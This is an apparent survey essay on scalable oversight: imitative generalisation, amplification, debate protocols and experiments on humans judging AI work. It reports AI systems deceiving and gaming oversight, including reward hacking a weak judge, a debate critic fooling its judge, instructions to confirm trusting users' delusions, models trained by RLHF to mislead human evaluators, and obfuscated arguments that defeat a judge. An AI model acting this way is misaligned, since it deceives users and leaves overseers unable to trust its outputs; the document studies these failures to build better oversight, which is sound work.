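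Barnes acknowledged that the dog example is artificial. In practice, someone would give the labellers a breed guide, or let them look through D and make their own notes. The scheme is worth using only when the pattern is too complicated for people to learn from a few examples. It also assumes that networks can imitate human judgement well. Since people can't state the prior probability of a guidebook, Barnes proposed asking them to compare pairs of guidebooks, then fitting a model to their choices, as RLHF does with answers.

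### Finding a Z that people can use

A network's weights are numbers, so training can calculate which small change to each of them would improve the score. This doesn't work for a text, because replacing one word with another isn't a small numerical change. Christiano said that searching for Z has to be nearly as easy as training a network directly on D, but that it looks harder. He suggested letting people write candidate texts or edit the current one, training a network to imitate how they explore, and then searching within that network's compact internal representation.

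Researchers have since searched over hypotheses written in words, on a much smaller scale. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), a language model proposes concepts that might connect a few examples, and Bayes' rule weighs them. The researchers fitted the prior to data on what share of people judged a new item to belong with the examples, so it is a learned human prior. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) has a language model suggest revisions as experimental results come in. The method matched human behaviour better with hypotheses in English than in formal languages, and it was more accurate at the task than other recent methods. However, its prior simply favours short or simple hypotheses. These results make the search look less hopeless than it did in 2020, but they are little evidence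 about a Z that has to hold everything a large network has learned, since a concept in these experiments is a short phrase or rule.

The size of Z is a separate problem. In an April 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk, Barnes gave the example of writing down everything learned by AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. The text would be far too inefficient to optimise, and nobody could understand it. Christiano imagined a Z as large as a library, which people would consult through debate or amplification, two ways of using AI to break a question into pieces a person can judge. One commenter objected that the models helping people use the library would also have to generalise from D to D*. Christiano replied that he would train the helpers on both sets or use separate helpers for each, but never train them only on D and then run them on D*.

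A readable Z would solve only part of the software company's problem. A handbook distilled from millions of short changes could teach engineers about kinds of bug they had never heard of, but they still would not have time to read twenty thousand lines. The scheme gives people knowledge they lack, so they need some other kind of help when the obstacle is attention.

Text may also be the wrong medium for Z. Barnes imagined a blind person labelling photographs from written instructions, which would have to explain how to find the edges of objects pixel by pixel. It would be much easier to give that person a network with annotated parts, such as a detector for floppy ears and another for fluffy coats. Z would then be the network plus its annotations, and the search would adjust them together. But the annotations could be wrong. If the search labelled the snow detector "husky detector", people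 who trusted the label would still classify every photograph in D correctly. People would have to catch the error when judging Z's prior plausibility. Someone who saw that the supposed husky detector took no input from the detectors for ears, tail or coat should judge the annotation implausible.

The scheme could also be defeated by an even simpler hypothesis, in which Z just tells people to copy the output of a large network trained on D in the ordinary way. This Z would fit D very well, but the developer would again be relying on the network to extrapolate. Barnes explained on AXRP that the human prior has to give this hypothesis a low enough probability that one which makes some of the network's structure explicit can beat it. Barnes thought that was probably doable but very confusing, because it depends on how to represent hypotheses so that the more explicit one exists and the search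 can find it.

This brings the proposal close to Microscope AI, an idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. In Microscope AI, people train a network, study what it has learned, and use that knowledge themselves without ever deploying the network. Barnes described imitative generalisation as searching directly for something people can understand, instead of extracting it from a finished network. It also provides a standard for interpretability, since a network's annotations are good if people who rely on them can label D correctly. Someone who believed that a boat detector was a pointy-ear detector would soon mislabel dogs. But a mislabelled snow detector would pass this test, so here too the prior has to rule out errors that appear only on D*.

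About a year after his post, Christiano said he had moved away from the idea of a vast text and now expected that Z would have to reflect the structure of the ordinary trained network. Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, thought Z would likely be the network's weights. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that, if they are right, imitative generalisation becomes a version of Microscope AI, and its success depends on whether people can learn to interpret networks.

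### What people believe beforehand

Somebody has to judge Z, even if it is short and perfectly clear. One critic of Barnes's post objected that people are bad at assigning prior probabilities even to simple statements, and that this is the main reason they need science. Barnes replied that science mostly works by collecting data and measuring how well theories fit, and that scientists still have to choose among the endless theories that fit equally well. People could also adopt a network's prior if they decided, after careful thought with AI help, that it was better than their own.

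This is a fair defence of the choice of standard, but it doesn't make the human prior accurate. Physicists in 1880 would have given the luminiferous aether a high prior. Under this scheme, their mistake would have affected every answer about D* that the existing data did not settle, and the network would have learned to imitate those answers.

The method may also perform poorly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that there is no reason to expect a model trained purely by imitation to exceed the people it imitates. Here those people can consult Z, which should help. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to answering each question after a few hours with Wikipedia. But Christiano conceded that the basic version would not even match a person who had spent years practising on D, because much of what such a person learns never gets written down. For example, experienced engineers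 often sense that a change is risky before they can say why, and a network trained directly on D can learn patterns of that kind. If the readable method is clearly worse, developers will be tempted to use the directly trained network instead.

The scheme also doesn't prevent rare failures, as Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in the comments on Christiano's post. A network that gives a catastrophic answer once in 10,000 times will probably get through training on 1,000 human answers without giving one, but it has about a 63% chance of giving at least one in its next 10,000 answers. Christiano agreed, but replied that developers previously "weren't even in the game", since nobody could tell good behaviour from bad on D* at all, and that they could now apply ordinary methods for finding rare failures. He also expected the network to remain vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered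 slightly to fool it.

Rohin Shah added that giving a system an incentive to generalise as people do doesn't guarantee that it will. It might seek power, and give the human answer only as a means to that end. *Notes on Learning the Prior* agrees, and points out that the "IID" assumption is an idealisation, since a deployed model might learn to tell the date or work out that nobody can modify it any more.

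### Ten versions of one claim

Prior(Z) is the probability that everything in Z is true. People can judge a single claim, such as whether huskies probably look like wolves, but nobody can say how likely it is that everything in a library is right. *Learning the smooth prior* (Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger, 2022) explains why having people score each claim separately and multiplying the results goes wrong.

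Suppose the claim that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf has a 90% chance of being true. If a text restates it nine times, with "big" for "large", or "very similar to a wolf" for "looks quite like a wolf", the ten versions are true or false together, so the chance that all of them are true is still about 90%. Scoring each version separately and multiplying the scores would give 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the text instead added the unrelated claim that tomatoes are usually red, also at 90%, multiplying would correctly give 81% for the pair.

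The error grows with the size of Z. If a guidebook contains fifty independent claims, each with a probability of 90%, its log prior should be 50 × ln 0.9, or about −5.3. If it repeats each claim so that it appears ten times, scoring every statement separately gives −52.7, although the repeats add no information. In the husky table, a photograph of a husky on grass was worth 2.9 points, so the repetition lowers the score by as much as sixteen such photographs. The search would therefore select a shorter guidebook without the repetition, even if it got all sixteen photographs wrong.

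Separate scoring can also rate a text too highly. Irving uses an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, without vouching for the economics. Suppose economic stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to price, and higher minimum wages make sense only if it responds weakly. Someone might give each policy a 50% chance of being sensible. Multiplying these gives a text that recommends both a 25% chance of being right, but on those assumptions it cannot be right.

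Deleting the duplicates would fix the husky guidebook, and it would work in general if claims fell into separate groups of restatements. But if Z is a network that generates statements, it probably represents them as points in a continuous space, where one can move in small steps from the husky claim to the tomato claim. Each statement along the way would be closely related to its neighbours, even though the two ends are unrelated, so there is no natural place to divide one group from the next. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points to an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which a language model produced sequences much like this. At one point the model went straight from "i can't do it" to "i can do it", and a Z containing both statements would have probability zero.

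Irving hoped it might be enough to ask people about small groups of claims, perhaps two at a time, and work out the whole from their answers. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this fails if taken literally. The claims that the roll is 1 or 2, that it is 1 or 3, and that it is 1 or 4 each have probability one half. Any two of them are both true only if the roll is 1, which has probability one quarter, and in that case all three are true. If the last claim is replaced with "the roll is 2 or 3", every single claim and every pair has the same probability as before, but the three can no longer all be true, so asking about pairs can't distinguish the two sets of claims.

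Shah thought ordinary debate between two AI systems could handle the problem. One debater says that Z has probability 10^−30 and the other says 10^−24. They split Z in half, find the half they disagree about, and continue until they are disputing a single sentence, such as whether a husky is a type of dog given everything else in Z. Irving replied that this seems to assume what is in question, because a person can judge the last sentence only by trusting that nothing in the rest of Z affects it. Shah thought the debaters could debate that too, quoting from Z. Irving had tried to imagine such a debate and couldn't, which he took as some evidence that no workable form exists, or at least that finding one would take effort.

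They came closer to agreement on whether an approximation might be good enough. Shah worried that a clever enough system would always find the cases where a rule about small groups fails. Irving answered that a rule can be slightly false and still safe if people know how far off it can be and leave enough margin. Computers round off their arithmetic, for example, but no system, however intelligent, will find an input that pushes a well-designed calculation past its error limits. Nobody has worked out such limits for human judgements about large sets of claims.

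Irving also saw a benefit in having to score Z as a whole. Suppose a program has crashed for one of twelve mutually exclusive reasons, and a dishonest system is asked about each in a separate conversation. It could call each reason 30% likely, and no single conversation would reveal that the probabilities add up to 360%. A working version of Christiano's scheme would have to estimate that total, so it could detect the lie.

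Researchers who turned to interpretability instead of this scheme would face the same difficulty. In a reply to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving wrote that some of a network's knowledge is statistical, and that he couldn't see how any tool could convey it to people without a similar simplifying assumption.

### Attempts so far

Nobody appears to have carried out the full procedure, in which people judge how plausible Z is and what follows from it, and those judgements guide a search over Z. Barnes told AXRP in 2021 that they had no version in mind that seemed likely to work, only a direction that seemed right. The following year, *Notes on Learning the Prior* included a section headed "Is it time to give up?" and left the question open, partly because its author found the underlying problems more fundamental the longer they thought about them.

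*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Caleb Biddulph and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to this proposal. The researchers kept a language model's weights fixed and improved only its written instructions. One model attempts many tasks, a second reads the attempts and their scores and proposes better instructions, and the cycle repeats with the best versions. Whatever the process learns is therefore written in text that people can read. The researchers tested this method in three settings with deliberately flawed scoring. In one, the score rewarded agreement with users' delusions, but only for users who trusted AI uncritically. The resulting instructions included explicit directions for recognising a trusting user and confirming that user's suspicions. Models that learned the same behaviour through reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned the distinction between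 trusting and other users in their reasoning.

The researchers then had a language model delete the objectionable instructions. Bad behaviour generally fell, and performance by the standard they really cared about rose. This is a crude form of what Christiano wanted the human prior to do: reject a rule that fits the data for a bad reason. However, the deletion happens after the search and so doesn't guide it. The instructions were readable, but in two of the three settings no set of them scored as well as reinforcement learning.

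A commenter on the post noted its "big similarities to imitative generalization" and knew of no empirical work on that idea. An important difference is that Christiano's Z scores well only if it helps people, or a network that imitates them, predict correctly, whereas the text in the post has to work on a language model. Some instructions in that text had effects that a human reader would not expect. After one round of deletions, the remaining text still advised the model to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", and that advice alone tended to make it confirm users' delusions with pseudoscience.

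## Decomposition and debate as ways to widen what people can check

Another family of methods helps people check the AI's work, which matters when they lack time rather than knowledge. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike pointed out that people don't become able to reliably evaluate harder tasks as AI improves, and proposed using AI to help people evaluate AI. Researchers call this scalable oversight. If it works, a long change moves from D* into D, because an engineer with the right help can tell with acceptable effort whether it is safe. The company could then train and test on random samples of long changes, as it does with short ones. The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* described the hope that every answer people rely on will be based on something a person fully understood, with the model serving only as a tool to get there.

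### From twenty thousand lines to one

Researchers proposed the three best-known methods in 2018. Amplification, from Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, starts with a model that can already answer small questions. A person facing a harder question breaks it into parts, gives each part to a copy of the model, and combines the answers. The developer then trains the model to give the combined answer in one step, and the person uses the improved model on even harder questions.

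Suppose the company's model is reliable on fifty-line changes. An engineer can review a 500-line change by splitting it into ten pieces and asking the model about each piece and how they fit together, for example which of them write to the same file. Once the model has learned to review 500 lines directly, the engineer can use it in the same way to review 5,000, and after one more round, 50,000.

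Recursive reward modelling, from Leike and colleagues, keeps the RLHF loop but gives the labellers assistants trained in earlier rounds. The company would first train models on jobs that engineers can judge alone, such as writing a test or tracing where a value comes from. With help from these models, engineers would compare reviews of longer code changes, fit a reward model to their choices and train a better reviewer. That reviewer would then help them judge harder work. At each stage, judging the work with help has to be easier than doing it.

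Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two models argue against each other and a person decides which one won. One model's gain is the other's loss, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. Barnes told AXRP that debate is closely related to amplification. Both break a question into a tree of smaller ones, but a debate follows only one branch, which the debaters choose.

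*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. One model has written a huge change, and a second model reviewing it claims that one of its functions returns the wrong value for a certain input. The writer traces the function step by step and arrives at the right value. The reviewer disputes one step, claiming that a library function called there does not behave as the writer described. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company's servers run a different version. An engineer can settle this by reading one line in the list of installed software, without understanding the rest of the change.

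Even if each exchange only halved the code in dispute, fifteen exchanges would narrow 20,000 lines to one. The engineer's verdict then serves as the reward for both models. If the writer can expect a good reviewer to find any bug, the best way to win is to write code without bugs.

### What the first proofs assumed

Complexity theory offers a way to measure how much debate could extend what a judge can check. It models the judge as a program that must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can check a completed sudoku of any size, even if it could not have solved the puzzle. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) restates the main result of 2018, that with debates of polynomial length the judge can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with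 a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and researchers believe that many of them are far beyond what the judge could solve or check alone. The judge may not have to read much of the debate, either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many bits of the transcript a judge must inspect, and concludes that a few human judgements can be enough for complex tasks.

The result depends on three assumptions: the question breaks down into steps that a person can judge, the person judges the final step correctly, and the honest debater can find the flaw in the opponent's argument. The 2018 proof met the third assumption by giving both debaters unlimited computing power.

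Nobody expected real debaters to have unlimited power. Barnes and Christiano explain in *Debate update* that the hope was that a capable model would have clever ways of representing a problem and could unpack only the parts a judge needed to see. After testing debate with people in 2020, they came to think this hope was too optimistic.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

In these experiments, people played the AI debaters and argued about physics problems in front of human judges. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. The debated problems were considerably harder, so the judges needed the debate to assess the answers.

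The dishonest debaters soon found tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. When dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, the researchers made both sides state explicit claims and objections. When they used a word in one sense and later claimed to have meant another, the researchers introduced cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved at the moment of the original statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. (With people, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate stood in for the copy.)

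The researchers then found a trick they could not stop, which they called the obfuscated argument. A debater defending a false claim F picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, then claims both that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true, but an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which.

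The debater can defend each claim with two more, built in a similar way, and still only one claim at the bottom will be false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims at the bottom, and a judge who checks one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of picking the false one. In the physics debates, people did this in ordinary language, with problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They chose subclaims that sounded like ones an honest debater would use and had about an even chance of being true if their answer was wrong.

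The honest debater could only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater can give the same reply to a sound argument, and the judge cannot easily tell the two situations apart. Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two of them, and each already had more than twenty steps. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a step for the honest side to win it. If an argument has sixty independent steps and each is 99% certain, the chance that all of them are right is about 55%.

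The code reviewer could face the same trick. Suppose both models have seen thousands of similar changes and can tell that this one will probably corrupt files. The writer lists hundreds of ways the change's parts might conflict and asserts that none of them occurs. The reviewer can infer that at least one of these assertions is false, but can't identify which one.

A reader suggested letting the debaters argue over whether an argument has this suspicious form. Barnes and Christiano thought that was the obvious next step, but worried that an expert's reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend in a debate. A physicist may only have a sense, from solving many problems, that one approach will get messy and another won't. Barnes and Christiano had turned to learning the prior partly because debate seemed poorly suited to this kind of knowledge.

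Amplification has an equivalent problem. A person may break a question into parts that the model doesn't know how to answer, and can't always tell the resulting wrong answer from a right one without working through every sub-question. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if the debaters have enough computing power to verify it. Debate could therefore still help with arguments too long for a person to follow, but only if the models can search them for errors.

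The experiments don't show how common the problem would be. Barnes and Christiano gave no success rate for the trick and had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. But the debaters used the trick without being told to, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that models trained to win debates may well discover it too.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

One way to avoid obfuscation is to make the debaters write out their whole argument, including answers to every plausible criticism. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved in 2024 that an honest debater with limited computing power can win under such rules. But the code writer would then have to document how and why every part of the change works, which would undo most of the work saved by following a single branch.

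Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, still follows a single branch but doesn't require anyone to locate the flaw. The prover gives an answer and breaks it into subclaims, and the estimator states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, says whether the probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim up in turn. This continues until a person judges the last subclaim.

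Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she gets its direction right, and loses the same amount if she gets it wrong. At the last step, the protocol compares Bob's estimate with the human judgement. At earlier steps, it compares his estimate for a claim with what his estimates for its parts imply. Alice also gets a small initial reward that depends on how well her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

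Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one, says that 90% is too low, and a person then judges the subclaim, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. Her average gain is zero, and she would do no better by saying that 90% is too high, so her obfuscated argument doesn't help her even though Bob never found the flaw.

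Bob could also abuse his role by giving low probabilities to the parts of an honest argument. This is why the protocol needs arguments to be stable. Suppose each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, in whatever combination does the most damage. The argument is ρ-stable if

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε

When a conclusion holds only if all of 100 subclaims are true, and they are, Bob can claim that exactly one is false and that he doesn't know which. His estimate for each is then 99%, only one percentage point off, yet his claim implies that the conclusion is certainly false. Here ρ is 100, and Alice can gain very little by challenging any single estimate. A conclusion might instead rest on a majority of published studies, two thirds of which support it. To overturn it, Bob has to reject a quarter of the supporting studies, so his estimates for them will be off by 25 percentage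 points on average. In this case ρ is 4, and Alice can easily gain by challenging them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice can beat any Bob if she has a stable argument made of subclaims she can answer. They also proved that for every dishonest Alice there is a Bob, with not much more computing power than she has, who beats her on average even when her argument is unstable. The protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, so it rejects both.

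This restriction could matter for software, since the natural argument that a program has no serious bug is that every part is correct and no two parts conflict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice should supply enough tests that together they are convincing, even if Bob doubts each one. They also suggest proving mathematical subclaims by computer and leaving the fuzzier ones to debate.

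The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs him needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it. Training would have to find him some other way. Bob's size also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. An early version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect. The July 2026 revision corrects this.

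*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaces Bob's estimates with a simpler task. He either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks one of her subclaims at random to dispute further. Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support her conclusion, when most do not. At least 17 of the 66 must then be false claims, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking one. Over three levels of debate, his chance of ending on a false claim is still about 1 in 64. If Alice claimed only 50 supporting papers at each level, a single false one would overturn her majority, and Bob's chance could be as low as 1 in 125,000.

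This protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee holds for each question rather than on average. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, which should make training more stable. Li and colleagues then proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it learns about human judgement only by asking questions. Any such protocol therefore needs a similar stability requirement for arguments. To accept more fragile arguments, researchers would have to assume something about how a person's answers to different questions are related.

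*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, from November 2026, questions the assumption in early theory that the AI could already solve the problem under debate. It argues that research on scalable oversight should focus on how models learn.

### Judges who are wrong in unknown places

All these proofs assume that the person's judgement at the last step is correct. If every engineer shares a misconception about the library, the wrong model will win a debate that narrows to that point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems still to solve, and cite a 2025 proposal by Irving.

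Irving separates the judges from the procedure that uses them. A human oracle, H, takes a question and returns an answer, which may vary because people are inconsistent. A verifier, M, is an idealised procedure for putting many questions to H and working out a conclusion from the answers. For a long code change, M might include questions about every line and every possible conflict, which would be far too much work to carry out in full. Debate is a way to find out what M would conclude with much less work. Even a perfect debate can therefore be no more accurate than M(H), the full procedure run with the judges' actual answers.

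M can average out H's random errors by repeating questions, but where H is systematically wrong, M has to reach its conclusion through other questions. Irving's proposal assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which. The protocol lets Bob, who argues against Alice's claim, choose any set of questions up to that fraction and replace the human answers with whatever he likes. If the debaters have unlimited power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that holds whichever questions and answers Bob picks. The outcome is less clear when their power is limited.

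An argument that needs all 100 answers to be right fails if Bob replaces even one of them, while an argument that relies on a two-thirds majority can survive many replacements. Tolerating human error therefore requires much the same redundancy as stability does.

The fraction ε also has to refer to a particular pool of questions, and that pool is hard to choose. Engineers may be wrong on only 1% of the questions that come up in ordinary work, but debaters trained to win may steer towards questions that nobody normally asks, and most of these could fall within that 1%. ε may also give Bob too much freedom. If the pool contains a million questions, an ε of 1% lets him replace 10,000 answers, which might cover everything relevant to one particular change. Alice could then never win, even with a perfect argument.

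Measuring ε is also hard, because it requires correct answers to questions that judges get wrong. Irving suggested that for some questions a larger team of experts with more time could supply them. If that isn't possible, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then reduce it slightly. This would show roughly the largest ε at which the system is still useful, but not how often the judges are wrong.

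### Whether any protocol works at scale

Irving, now chief scientist of the alignment research organisation Resolution, told 80,000 Hours in August 2026 that "none of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale". He thinks obfuscated arguments are likely to affect every form of scalable oversight once models go beyond what people can reliably supervise. Experiments may not reveal this yet, because current models lose accuracy after a few turns of argument, while people can debate for hours.

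Irving thinks AI companies are more hopeful largely because they trust good behaviour to generalise as models grow. He recalled that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, held this view when they worked together at OpenAI around 2018. Irving's doubts come partly from Sparrow, a DeepMind model that avoided racist statements when answering factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

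The most direct recent evidence for debate comes from DeepMind. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge, and used the correct answers only to measure the results. When the judge saw just the solution, the model learned to fool it, and rewards kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers instead reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

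Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post about the same work, argue that developers will need AI judges anyway, since people can't grade attempts millions of tokens long. Debate improves such a judge by using the trained model's own abilities to find its mistakes, so the help should increase as the model becomes more capable. After training, the developer uses only the model's first answer, so the critic doesn't have to be honest as long as it makes that answer better. They conclude that the approach "holds substantial promise", but don't claim that it will be enough.

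The method can also fail. Their critic wrote in capitals and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. In early runs without a length limit, it won almost every debate by fooling the judge, and accuracy collapsed. Limiting it to 150 words or fewer prevented this, but may also have kept it from explaining subtle errors. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models are trying to win. Models that were already misaligned could cooperate to deceive the judge.

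Other recent experiments leave it unclear how much of debate's benefit comes from the contest itself. Pfau examined one in which researchers generated several critiques of each solution and selected the most damaging. Averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques improved results a lot, but selecting the most damaging critique added little except in one coding test. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained models on prover-estimator debate, using long texts and questions with checkable answers. They reported misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

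Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with consultancy, in which a model argues for an answer without an opponent. On code, logic and mathematics, debate led to better judgements only when the judge was above a certain level of capability.

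## Experiments on people judging work they cannot fully check

All the methods so far depend on a person judging something correctly, such as whether a guidebook is plausible or which debater is right about a single line. Nobody can score such judgements on D*, so to measure how often people get them wrong, researchers choose a task whose answer they know and the judge does not. The case belongs to D for the researchers, who can compare each judgement with the truth, but it resembles one from D* for the judge.

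### A model between novices and experts

The best-known version of this design comes from Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). One of Cotra's examples was medical advice from GPT-3, a language model that contained more information about illness than most people know but didn't reliably give the best advice it could. People without medical training would try to get good advice from it without help from doctors, who would only mark the result at the end. Cotra called this "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between the novices' and the experts'. If the novices can match the doctors' judgements, their method might also work where no expert is available.

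In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues describe a simplified version they ran at Anthropic. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they needed no experts. One task used exam questions from school to professional level. The other used questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit so that nobody could read the whole story. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with a chat model's help and then a different 100 without it.

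| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 chains of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, vote weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The table leaves out two people, one from each group, who scored 84% and 89% without help. Bowman and colleagues excluded them because they did better than the model and so weren't novices, but acknowledged that this made it harder to see cases where the model was no help. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which nobody could do on D*.

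People using the model clearly did better than people or the model alone, but that doesn't show that they caught its mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations. On the exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, and those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest when people sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

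A rough calculation shows how well this strategy could work. Suppose people know the answers to a share k of the questions and guess among the four options on the rest. They scored 57.2% without the model, so k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.572, which makes k about 43%. If they accept the model's answers to the other 57%, and the model is right on 57.2% of those, they will score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. The participants scored 75.4% with it. The match is partly luck, since the model may do worse on questions that people find hard, but it shows that people can gain this much without catching any errors. On D*, where people don't know any of the answers, the strategy means accepting all of the model's answers.

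The story questions are better evidence of real checking. People couldn't have known the answers beforehand, and Recchia and colleagues found no link on these questions between the number of messages and accuracy. Participants couldn't read the story in five minutes, but they told Bowman and colleagues that they had asked the model for quotations and then looked for them in the text.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

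Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions from contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and few participants could do much better than guess. In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each after chatting with a version of GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who chatted with it 69%. Another group also read arguments that the model had written for both answers. They scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's own score.

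The second experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and revised their probabilities. They knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, before giving a final probability. Half of them also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look into when checking its answer.

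The suggestions made no significant difference. People who had them were right 73% of the time, and people without them 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so people who each spent about sixteen hours on research did no better than if they had accepted every answer it gave.

After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Many participants became surer when they found nothing that contradicted the model. One, struggling with a legal question, "had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

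Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research would expose 40% of wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. If the research turns up nothing, the chance that the answer is right rises to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6), or about 83%, so a careful person will become more confident in the wrong answers that research doesn't expose. But they will reject the wrong answers that research does expose, so their average confidence across all wrong answers will fall from 75% to 50%, whereas in the experiment it rose.

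Part of the trouble was that people didn't know where to look. Expert reviewers thought that only 39% of the suggestions for the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong would lead a non-expert towards the truth. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested simple forms of help, not more involved ones such as a debate over several turns.

### Automation bias

People also tend to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers call this automation bias and first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced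 readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

This matters for training because engineers who all see the same wrong verdict before reviewing a change will tend to make the same error. The bias is likely to be strongest where labels are hardest to get. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites research in which people deferred to an algorithm more as its output became harder to verify. It adds that showing people the algorithm's reasons doesn't consistently help, and sometimes makes them trust wrong recommendations more.

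### Answers that training made more convincing

In those experiments the model's answers were fixed. Under RLHF, the model changes in response to people's judgements, so it could learn to exploit their mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by having people judge answers that a model gave before and after this training. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer about a long story. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own test inputs.

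For the programs, the researchers imitated their student judges, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, by rewarding a program in training for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the tests, about 34 on average. For the stories, they used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies.

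The share of answers that judges approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the model was trained, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. For stories, the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that judges accepted, rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The students hadn't become careless, as they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them.

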